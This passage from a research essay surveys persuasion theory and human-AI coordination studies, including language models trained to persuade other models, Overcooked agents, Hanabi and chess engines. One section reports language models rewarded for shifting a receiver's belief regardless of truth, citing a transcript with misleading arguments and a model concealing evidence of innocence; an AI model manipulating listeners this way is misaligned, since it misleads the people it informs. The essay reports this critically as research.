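However, the judge does gain by the belief measure. She becomes certain that 40 of the defendants are innocent, and her average uncertainty falls from about 0.88 bits to 0.60. That knowledge doesn't improve her verdicts, because she would have acquitted those 40 anyway. It might help with another decision, such as which defendants should receive an apology. So using the belief measure alone can make a persuader look helpful.

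The prosecutor's success depends on committing to the investigation before he knows its result. If he could say anything he liked afterwards, he would always say "guilty", and the judge would ignore him. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same example to study when a speaker benefits from such a commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that real institutions often impose this kind of commitment, as when drug companies must register a trial before enrolling patients. They also prove that no other form of communication with the same listener can benefit the speaker more, so the model gives an upper limit on what a persuader could gain.

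A prosecutor who wanted just verdicts could use the same model of the judge to choose the investigation that reveals everything, and the judge would then be right every time. The colleague who picks blindly between two statements about the fault wants to help but knows nothing about his listener, and he still raises the technician's belief in C from 1/2 to an average of 3/4. A model of the listener and a shared interest therefore both contribute to useful communication. Premise 1 can be true without the listener benefiting, so the argument also needs premise 4.

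How much shared interest a listener needs depends on the situation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much the speaker reveals. In Crawford and Sobel's (1982) model, where the speaker makes no commitment and can send any message without penalty, the speaker reveals less when the two sides' preferences are further apart. For example, an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, but the adviser wants the action to be higher by a bias $b$. A listener who knows this can't trust precise figures, and in equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of a few intervals contains the number. There are at most seven intervals when $b = 0.01$ and at most two when $b = 0.12$.

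In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role, and the models revealed far more than the theory predicts. Excluding one model that often ignored the required format, their messages at $b = 0.12$ carried about 82% of the information about the number, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. The models typically reported the true number plus the bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. The reasoning models did not communicate in intervals unprompted, but they could when told how many intervals the theory allows, and between 20% and 99% of their messages then named a correct interval.

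Whether these advisers count as truthful depends on the listener. In the study, the listener was a statistical procedure fitted to past pairs of messages and numbers, so it learned to subtract the bias and lost almost no information. Someone who took the reported figure at face value would have chosen exactly the action the adviser wanted. The same message would therefore be almost fully informative for one listener and misleading for another. This supports the part of premise 1 about what the listener will infer.

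### Language models that practise persuasion

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned the prosecutor's situation into a training environment, using claims from four collections of arguments, including the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. One language model, the sender, argued for a claim, and a second, the receiver, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The instructions described the receiver as a rational Bayesian who knows that the sender is trying to influence it. The sender's score was the rise in the receiver's support, whether or not the claim was true.

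With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, a single message had little effect. DeepSeek-R1, the best sender, raised support by 0.23 points on average, and GPT-4o raised it by 0.06. Over three rounds, in which the sender could respond to the receiver's questions, DeepSeek-R1 raised support by 1.27 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and GPT-4o by 0.62. These models were current in early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

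Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 claims, rewarding it for how far it moved the receiver. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the 0.44 of an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Although it had trained against only one receiver, its gain also rose against two others, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of receiver affected the gain much more than training did, since even the untrained sender moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved the Llama receiver.

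These gains measure persuasion, not usefulness. In one published transcript, DeepSeek-R1 argues that seat-belt laws exist partly to raise money from fines. The receiver, which starts out neutral, asks for evidence that revenue is the main motive. DeepSeek-R1 replies that fines bring in billions and that smoking, which is deadlier, remains legal. Neither point is evidence of what lawmakers intended, yet the receiver begins to lean towards the claim. The sender earns its reward, and nobody checks whether the receiver's new opinion is more accurate than its old one. The sender also doesn't have to report unfavourable findings, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), language models play the prosecutor's game in words, and the prosecutor acknowledges evidence of innocence in some complaints and conceals it in others.

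The training study also doesn't show that the small model learned to model its listener. An improvement that carries over to new receivers could come from generally better arguments, which would fit the rival view that stock arguments work on many people. The senders' most common tactics were consistent with this: citing evidence, appealing to credibility and stressing the impact of the claim. The receivers also weren't people. When Cheng and You asked 45 participants to review transcripts, the participants found the direction of the receiver's updates reasonable in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. This suggests that the receiver is a plausible stand-in for a person, but it would take experiments on human listeners to establish how much the same messages would move people.

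### Listeners who are not Bayesian

The prosecutor example is relevant to human listeners even though no real judge calculates like this. People misjudge probabilities, and they rarely know how a speaker selected the evidence. Changing how the judge reasons changes how much she gains or loses, and she can easily end up worse off than before.

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers judges who give the wrong weight to their starting belief. In a simple version, with odds in place of probabilities,

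$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{w} \times \text{strength of the evidence}.$$

A Bayesian has $w = 1$. Someone who neglects base rates has a smaller $w$, which pulls their belief towards even odds. If the judge has $w = 0.5$ and the prosecutor knows it, he can include about 65% of the innocent defendants among those his investigation points to, up from 43%, and she will still convict. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts 76 and decides 54 of the cases correctly, fewer than the 70 she would get right by acquitting everyone. If he first presents a report with no information in it, her belief moves further towards even odds. He can then obtain 87 convictions, and she decides only 43 cases correctly.

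A judge who gives too much weight to base rates is better protected. With $w = 2$, the prosecutor can get only 18% of innocent defendants convicted, and the judge is right in 87 cases out of 100. If the prosecutor mistakes her for a Bayesian and uses his original investigation, she never convicts. Errors in human reasoning therefore make it more important for a speaker to know how the particular listener thinks, whether or not the speaker wants to help, so they are no argument against premise 1.

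A listener can also benefit from not knowing how the speaker chose the evidence. Sood and Best study a judge who doesn't know how the prosecutor designed his investigation and has to learn how far to trust it from a limited record of past cases. If the record is small, bad luck may make the investigation look worse than it is, and then she ignores it. To guard against this, the prosecutor has to make it more informative than he would for an ideal Bayesian, which leaves the judge better off. More data would help her interpret any given investigation more accurately, but it would also let him manipulate her more precisely, so she does best with a limited amount.

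Sood and Best find that even a speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants may not reveal everything if the listener has seen few examples. The speaker may do better to use the same message for a rare situation and a common one that calls for a similar action, because a listener who has never seen a separate message for the rare situation would not know how to respond to it.

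## Why human error matters more in cooperation than in competition

A speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants may still have to plan around the listener's limitations. Premise 2 of the argument for modelling people implies that training by zero-sum search doesn't teach an agent to do this. The premise is easier to test on actions than on words, because every pair of players in a game gets a score.

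### What a player can guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, let $U(\sigma,\tau)$ be the first player's average payoff when that player uses strategy $\sigma$ and the opponent uses $\tau$. The first player can look for the strategy whose worst case is best:

$$v = \max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\; U(\sigma,\tau).$$

If $\sigma^*$ is such a strategy, then $U(\sigma^*,\tau) \ge v$ for every $\tau$, because $v$ is the lowest average payoff that any opponent can hold it to. A player who wrongly assumes a perfect opponent still averages at least $v$, and can only miss out on extra winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who noticed this would win every time by playing paper.

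When the players share a payoff, the natural plan is the pair of strategies with the highest joint score, $w = \max_{\sigma,\tau} U(\sigma,\tau)$. If the partner does something else, the pair can't score more than $w$ and may score as little as the lowest payoff in the game. Assuming perfect play therefore doesn't guarantee the agent a minimum score, as it does in competition. The agent could still plan for the worst case, but in a shared kitchen that is a partner who blocks the doorway all day, and there is little point in planning for that.

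Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small game trees. In each, an AI agent chooses left or right, and then a person chooses left or right. In the competitive game, the agent goes right and expects 3 points, because it assumes the person will make the choice that is worst for the agent. If the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent goes left, expecting the person to complete a plan that earns each of them 8. If the person makes a mistake, they each get 1.

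Suppose that in both games the left branch leads to 1 or 8 and the right branch to 3 or 7, and that the person picks the wrong outcome half the time. The competitive agent goes right expecting 3 and averages 5. The cooperative agent goes left expecting 8 but averages 4.5, less than the 5 it would have averaged by going right. If the partner errs with probability $e$, going left is worth $8-7e$ and going right is worth $7-4e$, so the cooperative agent should go left only if $e$ is below 1/3. To choose well, it needs an estimate of $e$, which is a very simple behaviour model. Such an estimate could help the competitive agent only if its opponent errs more than two-thirds of the time.

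The chess engine that advised a weak player to give up a knight was in the same position as a cooperative agent, because the player's result could at best match the engine's evaluation.

The guarantee has limits even in competition. Self-play only approximates $\sigma^*$, so an unusual opponent may still find a weakness. The guarantee also protects only the players, so in a zero-sum debate between two AI agents, it does not extend to the person judging. Within those limits, the guarantee helps explain how programs like AlphaZero can beat people without ever having played against one. Carroll and colleagues note that mixed teams of people and AI agents have also done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but they suspect this reflected the agents' individual skill more than their teamwork.

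### Practising with a copy of a human player

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested for the cooperative problem in their version of *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. The study used five kitchen layouts. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide. In another, a counter separates them and neither can make a soup alone.

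The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout and split the recordings into two halves. From each half they trained a clone, a network that imitates the recorded players. One clone served as a practice partner, and the other, called the proxy, stood in for an unfamiliar person at test time. They then compared an agent trained by self-play, one from a population of three agents trained together, and one trained by reinforcement learning with the practice clone. Most of the agents trained with the clone began with self-play and switched to the clone gradually, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work.

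The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own kind, but with the proxy they struggled to match the score a clone achieved in their place. The agent that had practised with a clone did much better. The proxy's mistakes lower the score any partner can reach, but they don't explain the gap, because an agent trained with the proxy itself faced the same mistakes and scored far higher than the self-play agent.

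The self-play agents failed because they had learned habits that only a copy of themselves would share. In a kitchen with two pots, one agent used only the top pot and waited for its soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents relied on everyone going round in the same direction and kept colliding with people who didn't. These failures came from training without people, or at least without anyone who behaved differently from the agents, and not from competition. Premise 2 therefore holds for cooperative self-play as well as for zero-sum training.

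Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner, which finds its moves by search, in the two layouts where the computation was feasible. When the planner assumed an optimal partner, its score dropped sharply with the proxy, partly because its plans relied on the proxy moving much faster than it did. The planner's score improved when it was given the proxy's exact policy, but was much lower when it used the first clone as its model of the proxy, because the two players often got stuck repeating the same moves until the game ended. To keep the computation manageable, both players always took the action they rated most likely, so no random move could break the loop. The result therefore probably exaggerates how much an inaccurate model would harm a more flexible agent, but a wrong model can still be worse than none, as it was for the colleague who misjudged what the technician knew.

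With real people, practising with a clone gave a smaller advantage. Each of 60 participants played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the clone scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better one in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them, which helps the most rigid agents most. They left out 41 games in which the person did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When they put the uncooperative games back in, the advantage over the population agent remained significant, but the one over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$).

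These results may have another explanation. A clone of a human player behaves less predictably than a self-play agent, so its practice partner encounters a wider range of situations. That partner may have learned to cope with surprises without learning anything about people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population training should also have added variety and didn't help. However, their population had only three members, which may have ended up playing in much the same way.

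### Varied partners without human data

Two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) based a training method called Fictitious Co-Play on this alternative explanation. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to play with all 96 saved versions, which were kept fixed. The different starting points produce different habits, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise. The earlier versions stand in for people who aren't very good at the game.

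In a test with 114 people, pairs that included the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than pairs that included an agent trained by self-play, one trained in a population of 32 agents, or one trained with a model that imitated people. Participants also preferred it to all three. The Fictitious Co-Play agent used the two pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

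Most of the benefit came from training with poor players. Removing the untrained and half-trained partners from training cut the agent's deliveries per game from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a randomly acting partner. Its scores with real people also fell significantly. An agent trained only with experts, however varied their habits, is not exposed to the mistakes that disrupt cooperation.

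Each of these methods chooses an agent $C$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\left[V(C,P)\right],$$

where $V(C,P)$ is the score of $C$ with partner $P$, and $D$ is the distribution of partners in training. In self-play $D$ contains only a copy of $C$, in Carroll and colleagues' method it ends up containing one human clone, and in Fictitious Co-Play it contains 96 artificial players. An agent should do well with people to the extent that $D$ covers the ways they play. A single clone may cover them poorly even though it is the only one of these partners made from human data.

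The comparison between Fictitious Co-Play and the human clone therefore varied both the source and the number of partners. The clone was also at a disadvantage because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five human games per layout. They mention other work in which practising with several clones made agents more robust, although that work tested them with artificial partners. They suggest combining human-like play with variety.

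*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) replied that artificial partners won't be enough in tasks that depend on the particular ways people fall short of ideal play. To get more out of human data, the paper starts the clone from a network that already plays well in many kitchens and then adjusts it to human games, so the clone only has to learn how people depart from good play. In tests with simulated people, agents that had practised with ordinary clones did even worse than self-play agents, while agents that had practised with the improved clones did best. Doing better than agents that practised with one weak clone is therefore not good evidence that human models are unnecessary.

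### Partners from a generative model

Even 96 partners cover only a few of the ways two people might share a kitchen. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to generate an unlimited number of them. The method, GAMMA, trains one network to compress the record of a game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that captures a player's style. A second network turns any $z$ back into a player. Choosing new values of $z$ creates new partners, including blends of existing ones, and an agent then learns to play with them through reinforcement learning.

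Eighty people tested the agents in two layouts. One was Counter Circuit, a ring-shaped kitchen where cooks can carry ingredients round or pass them over a central counter. The other, Multi-strategy Counter, adds a choice between onion and tomato soup, and a cook who puts the wrong ingredient in the pot can ruin the dish. In this harder layout, the best of the agents that had practised directly with artificial partners averaged 64 points, while an agent that practised with generated partners based on the same population averaged 88.

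The study also weakened the case against human data. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent that had practised with an ordinary human clone beat every agent that had practised directly with an artificial population, including Fictitious Co-Play. The best agent in both layouts used both kinds of data, and scored 60% and 43% higher than the strongest earlier methods. To train it, Liang and colleagues first trained the generative model on artificial players, then adjusted it with a few dozen human games and chose values of $z$ close to those of the human players. Training the generative model on human games alone was less reliable and improved on the ordinary clone in only one layout. Human data seems to have been most useful for deciding which of a very large number of possible partners were worth practising with.

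A generative model can't supply what is missing from its training data. One of the artificial populations never learned to make tomato soup, so the partners generated from it didn't either, and the resulting agent did poorly with people.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, replaced random sampling with a search for difficult partners. In their method, GOAT, a second learner called the adversary picks the value of $z$. If its goal were simply to make the pair's score as low as possible, it would run into the problem with worst-case planning in cooperation. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried this, the adversary concentrated on partners that earned little with anyone, such as one that stood still in a corner. They therefore had it maximise regret instead:

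$$\text{regret} = V(P,P) - V(C,P).$$

Here $V(P,P)$ is the partner's score with a copy of itself. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with its copy, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Regret is high only when a partner can cooperate well but the agent has not yet learned to cooperate with it. The generative model stays fixed during this training, so the adversary cannot invent saboteurs.

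In a test with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in the Multi-strategy Counter layout. In Counter Circuit it did not differ significantly from GAMMA, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score. In both layouts, GOAT used no human data and still beat the agent that had practised with a human clone. But the test did not include the version of GAMMA that Liang and colleagues had adjusted to human games, which was the best agent in their study. The results show that well-chosen artificial partners can train an agent better than a simple human clone can, but they leave open whether human data would improve GOAT too.

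### Modelling people or expecting them to vary

The most varied training partners do not always produce the best teammate. In a paper in the workshop proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues, Hedayatian and colleagues compared five training populations across six *Overcooked* layouts. The population whose members differed most in the jobs they did produced the worst teammate, with a normalised score of 0.24 when paired with unfamiliar artificial partners. The best teammate scored 0.51.

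They also tested whether each agent was keeping track of its partner by swapping the partner for another one from training halfway through a game and measuring how much the score fell. The swap should lower the score if the agent has formed expectations about its partner, but not if it plays the same way with everyone. The score fell most for the best teammate, by 32.8 points. It rose by 8.6 for the worst, which suggests that this agent had learned a routine that ignored its partner. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between the fall in score and success with new partners was 0.7, compared with −0.4 for variety in the jobs done. This result is promising but tentative, because with only five populations a correlation of 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

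More variety among training partners can backfire, plausibly because an agent may learn a compromise that works tolerably with all of them, which is easier than learning to recognise each type and respond to it. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) avoid this by sorting the training partners into groups that play well together and training a specialist teammate for each group. During a game, the agent watches its new partner, works out which group the partner most resembles and hands control to the matching specialist.

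On average, this agent did better than a single generalist trained with the same partners. It matched or beat the generalist in six of seven layouts when the players could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. In one difficult layout, both improved as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75, but the agent with specialists improved more. All the test partners were artificial, so these results don't yet show that people would benefit.

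The agent predicts its partner's next short-term goal, such as fetching an onion from a particular pile. Despite the paper's title, this is a model of behaviour that doesn't include the partner's beliefs. Replacing the goals with simple predictions of movements and button presses lowered the average score only slightly. Recognising the type of partner seems to have mattered more than describing the partner in mental terms.

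The most recent results suggest that an agent can learn to recognise types of partner without a separate module. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues proposed training one agent on many different kitchens, in the hope that this would force self-play to find more general ways of cooperating. Jha and colleagues (2025) trained self-play agents in this way and found that they cooperated well with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their agent practised with six self-play agents, saved at several stages of training, in thousands of computer-generated kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. Because that depends partly on the partner's next move, the agent had to anticipate its partner to predict well.

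In a test with 73 people in two layouts, this agent scored higher than all five rivals, and participants found it the most adaptable. It had never trained in either layout, while four of the rivals had trained specifically on them. Its advantage didn't come from an unusually varied set of training partners. On a measure of how differently partners acted in the same situation, its set scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and well below the most varied rival's 0.43. The test with people left out GAMMA, GOAT and any agent that had practised with a human clone, so it doesn't show how the new agent compares with them.

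Zhang and colleagues then used a simple classifier to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. Its predictions were better than chance and became more accurate as the game went on. With human partners, its estimates loosely tracked how much experience of *Overcooked* they reported. The same classifier found no such information in an agent trained only by self-play in many kitchens. The first agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled enough to help fill it, but with a weaker partner it used the onion to complete the soup in the other pot.

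This agent had no human data, yet it learned a rough behaviour model that carried over to people. Whether an agent needs human data is therefore a separate question from whether it needs a model of its partner. In *Overcooked*, human data is helpful but not essential, since agents trained without any have repeatedly beaten agents trained with a simple clone. A model of the partner looks more important, because if partners call for different responses, an agent can't respond well to each without working out, in some form, which kind it has. Training with varied partners encourages it to learn this, but the worst teammate in Hedayatian and colleagues' study shows that it may not learn it.

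Training with artificially varied partners also relies on assumptions about people, even when it uses no human data. Half-trained agents make useful partners only because their mistakes happen to resemble those of human beginners in ways that matter for the game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a similar benefit from practising with varied, suboptimal partners, in a test with 40 people. In a different task, people's mistakes might look nothing like those of a half-trained network. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a method without human data may produce poor teammates if people have aims that the score doesn't capture.

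### What a game without messages shows about communication

The cooks in these games can't talk, but their actions show what they plan to do. Someone who walks towards the plates plans to serve the soup, so a good partner will go for an onion instead. One participant in Liang and colleagues' study started leaving onions on the counter to save time and noticed that the agent began to do the same. These games can therefore show whether an agent recognizes what its partner is doing and responds in a way the partner can use, which are skills that also matter in conversation.

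A high score isn't always evidence of either. In some kitchens, an agent can do well by making most of the soup alone, or the person can make up for a poor agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore tests agents only in layouts where a high score requires cooperation. Ratings from the human partner can also reveal differences that don't show up in the score. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people clearly preferred playing with the agent that had practised with a human clone, although it delivered about as many soups as the one from a jointly trained population.

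The standard game also gives an agent little reason to model beliefs. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither can be wrong about where the onions are in the way Sally is wrong about her marble. An agent may be unsure of its partner's skill and plans, but a behaviour model can handle those. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a more demanding set-up in which people make burritos with an AI partner while seeing only part of the kitchen, so one cook may know something the other doesn't. This game still leaves out deception, because the players share a reward and so can't gain by misleading each other. Success in such games therefore can't support premise 4, that agents will use their models for the listener's benefit.

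A small signalling game in Ni and colleagues' paper is closer to language. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. Bob then guesses the number or declines to guess. The pair gains a point if he is right, loses one if he is wrong and scores nothing if he declines. After each of the 16 rounds, Bob learns the true number. Pairs that train together develop a private code, such as A for 1, C for 2, B for 3 and D for 4. There are 24 such codes.

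Bob can score 16 with the Alice he trained with. With a stranger whose code is chosen at random, each signal has the meaning he expects only one time in four. If he always guesses according to his own code, he averages $\tfrac14 - \tfrac34 = -\tfrac12$ per round, or −8 over the game, so he would do better not to guess. If he instead expects strangers' codes to vary, he can decline to guess the first time he sees a new signal, remember what it turned out to mean, and work out the fourth signal by elimination. He then skips guessing in about three rounds and averages a score of about 13.

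In this game, an agent that expects partners to use different codes does almost as well as one that knows its partner's code, but only because there are just four signals and someone reveals the answer after every round. With ten signals, there would be more than 3.6 million possible codes. Conversation has far more possible meanings, and speakers rarely confirm what they meant after each sentence. Agents trained through self-play have had this problem in the card game Hanabi, where they invented hints that no human partner would immediately understand.

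If Alice were a person, Bob could probably score 16 from the start by assuming that A means 1, B means 2, and so on. The rules don't favour that code over the other 23, but people would choose it because they know the order of the alphabet. Bob can learn that only from people or their writing. Human data is therefore likely to matter more for communication than in a kitchen, where the layout and the recipe already rule out most ways of working together.

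## Combining search with imitation of people in Hanabi, chess and Diplomacy

The card game Hanabi gives players few ways to communicate, so the meaning of each signal matters a lot. The team tries to build five piles of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and can see the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint that points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Each card played correctly earns a point, up to 25, and the third mistake ends the game.

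Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal content. For example, pointing out a single red card might mean "play this one now". Agents that train together develop private codes in Hanabi too. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, mention learned agents that gave a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. A human partner would have to watch many games to work out this code.

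This problem doesn't show up in scores with familiar partners. In published results that Siu and colleagues collected, an agent called SAD averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 3.0 with agents it had not trained with. An improved version averaged 21.1 with unfamiliar agents but only 9.2 with people. These figures come from studies with different test conditions, so they are only roughly comparable.

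*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposed a training method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary codes. The five colours play identical roles in Hanabi, so a code in which red and blue hints mean different things would be one of many equally good codes, and a stranger would have no reason to expect it. In a small test with people, the Other-Play agent averaged 15.8 points, significantly more than a self-play agent. But the method doesn't eliminate every private code, since the hint about the fifth card came from agents trained this way.

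Bots trained to negotiate in English can also drift away from the way people use it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built bots that negotiated over books, hats and balls. The full set of items was worth 10 points to each side, but each side had its own private values for the individual items, and neither scored if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues and then practised negotiating for points. When both bots kept learning during practice, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore let only one bot learn, kept its partner fixed as an imitation of a human negotiator, and mixed in further training on the human dialogues.

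These measures kept the English intelligible, but the fixed partner was still a poor substitute for a person. The bot that combined practice with planning ahead reached a deal with the fixed partner 94% of the time and averaged 8.3 points. With people, it reached a deal only 57% of the time and averaged 4.6 points, about the same as the 4.7 of a bot that only imitated people. It tended to repeat the same demand, and people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Its human partners also did worse, averaging 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for those who negotiated with the imitating bot.

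Newer language models start with far more knowledge of English, but practising with copies of themselves still has side effects. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports that self-play made dialogues less diverse and did not appear to teach negotiation tactics, based on cooperative and competitive versions of the same negotiation game.

### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

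Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The participants did not know which partner was which. Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly ($p = 0.71$), although a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

Participants strongly preferred SmartBot to the learned agent. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and felt that it understood them better. Only the comparison of mental workload did not favour SmartBot, and some participants said that the learned agent demanded little effort because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Experienced players rated the learned agent lower than novices did. The three people who reached 24 points with it still gave SmartBot the strongest preference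 the questionnaire allowed.

SmartBot has no model of the individual it plays with, but its rules include common human conventions, so an experienced player can guess what its hints mean. This similarity to human play seems to have made it a more acceptable partner without raising the score.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a larger experiment with 241 people. A team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures, such as the variety of the agent's actions and its ability to team up with other AI agents. The partners included SmartBot and several agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that starts with an agent that acts only on information from the game itself, without inferring anything from its partner's behaviour.

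### Searching without straying far from human play

Somebody had to write SmartBot's conventions by hand. Human-regularised search takes them from records of human games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, train an imitation policy $\tau$ on those records and then choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

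Here $Q(a)$ is the value that the search assigns to action $a$. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from $\tau$, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely choose. The number $\lambda$ determines how heavily the objective penalises departures from human play.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so $Q(a)-\lambda\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

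$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose people choose action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, and the search values A at 0 and B at 1. The agent then gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of $0.1\,e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 2$, it picks B about 15% of the time, only slightly more often than people do. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it picks B 45% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ almost always.

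If all the actions have the same value, the formula reduces to $\tau$ and the agent does what people do. This is useful for communication, because many codes would work equally well if both sides knew them. In the signalling game with Alice and Bob, for example, the agent would use the alphabetical code that people expect. But the agent will hardly ever use a signal that people never use, even one that would be easy to understand.

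The formula determines only how the agent acts. Predictions of how the partner will respond affect its actions only through $Q$, so an agent regularised towards human play can still misjudge its partner.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used the method to build a Hanabi partner in three steps. First, they trained a clone on about 235,000 human games. A plain clone tends to play worse than the strong players in its data, so they improved it with regularised search, using several values of $\lambda$ to produce players of different strengths. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train a partner for these simulated people, with a penalty for departing from the clone. Third, the partner itself searched during each game, staying close to its trained policy while avoiding serious blunders in unfamiliar situations.

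In the first test, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with this agent, one with a human expert they did not know, and one with a simpler agent trained to play with a plain clone. A game scored zero if the team lost all three lives.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
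| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts, but the difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. Human experts were much better partners for other experts, probably because they shared a few well-known sets of conventions. Their expertise helped much less with beginners, who did not know these conventions.

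In the second test, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.2 points and achieved a perfect score in 32% of games with the regularised agent, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the simpler one. Neither difference was significant at the usual threshold ($p = 0.097$ and $p = 0.058$). The two tests support training with human data more strongly than they support regularisation, since the simpler agent also used human data. Hu and colleagues did not include an agent trained without human data in either test.

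Playing Hanabi with people remains difficult. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a benchmark that uses human-like stand-ins for people, calls for methods that make better use of limited human data. Mirakhor (2026) presents a more recent agent, BEACON, in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*. BEACON sorts recorded games by the conventions the players used, trains a specialist for each group, and then trains another agent to play with all the specialists. When playing with people, BEACON did about as well as a leading agent trained with off-belief learning.

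### Chess engines as predictors and partners

Limiting a chess engine's search makes it lose more often, but doesn't give it the particular misunderstandings that beginners have. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) limited how far ahead Stockfish could look and measured how well each version predicted people's moves. Stronger versions predicted better for players at almost every level, including quite weak players. The self-play engine Leela predicted human moves better than the limited versions of Stockfish, but no version of it matched players of a particular level.

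The Maia engines, which imitate human players, solved this. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine versions, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to its own band. Jacob and colleagues later tested three of them on players in their own bands and measured accuracies of 51% to 53%. This is a good result because a position usually allows dozens of moves and different people choose different ones.

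Adding a little regularised search made the predictions slightly better. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated about 1100. This fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead. When the search had too much influence, accuracy fell below that of plain imitation. With some settings, the engine predicted people better than the imitator did and also beat it in more than 90% of games, so an engine can play both better and more like a person, up to a point. Jacob and colleagues did not test these engines against people.

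Hamade and colleagues asked whether a strong engine could become a better partner for a weak player. They used two formats, in which teams of one strong and one weak player face each other:

- In the *tag team* format, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak player makes it, and they may not consult each other.
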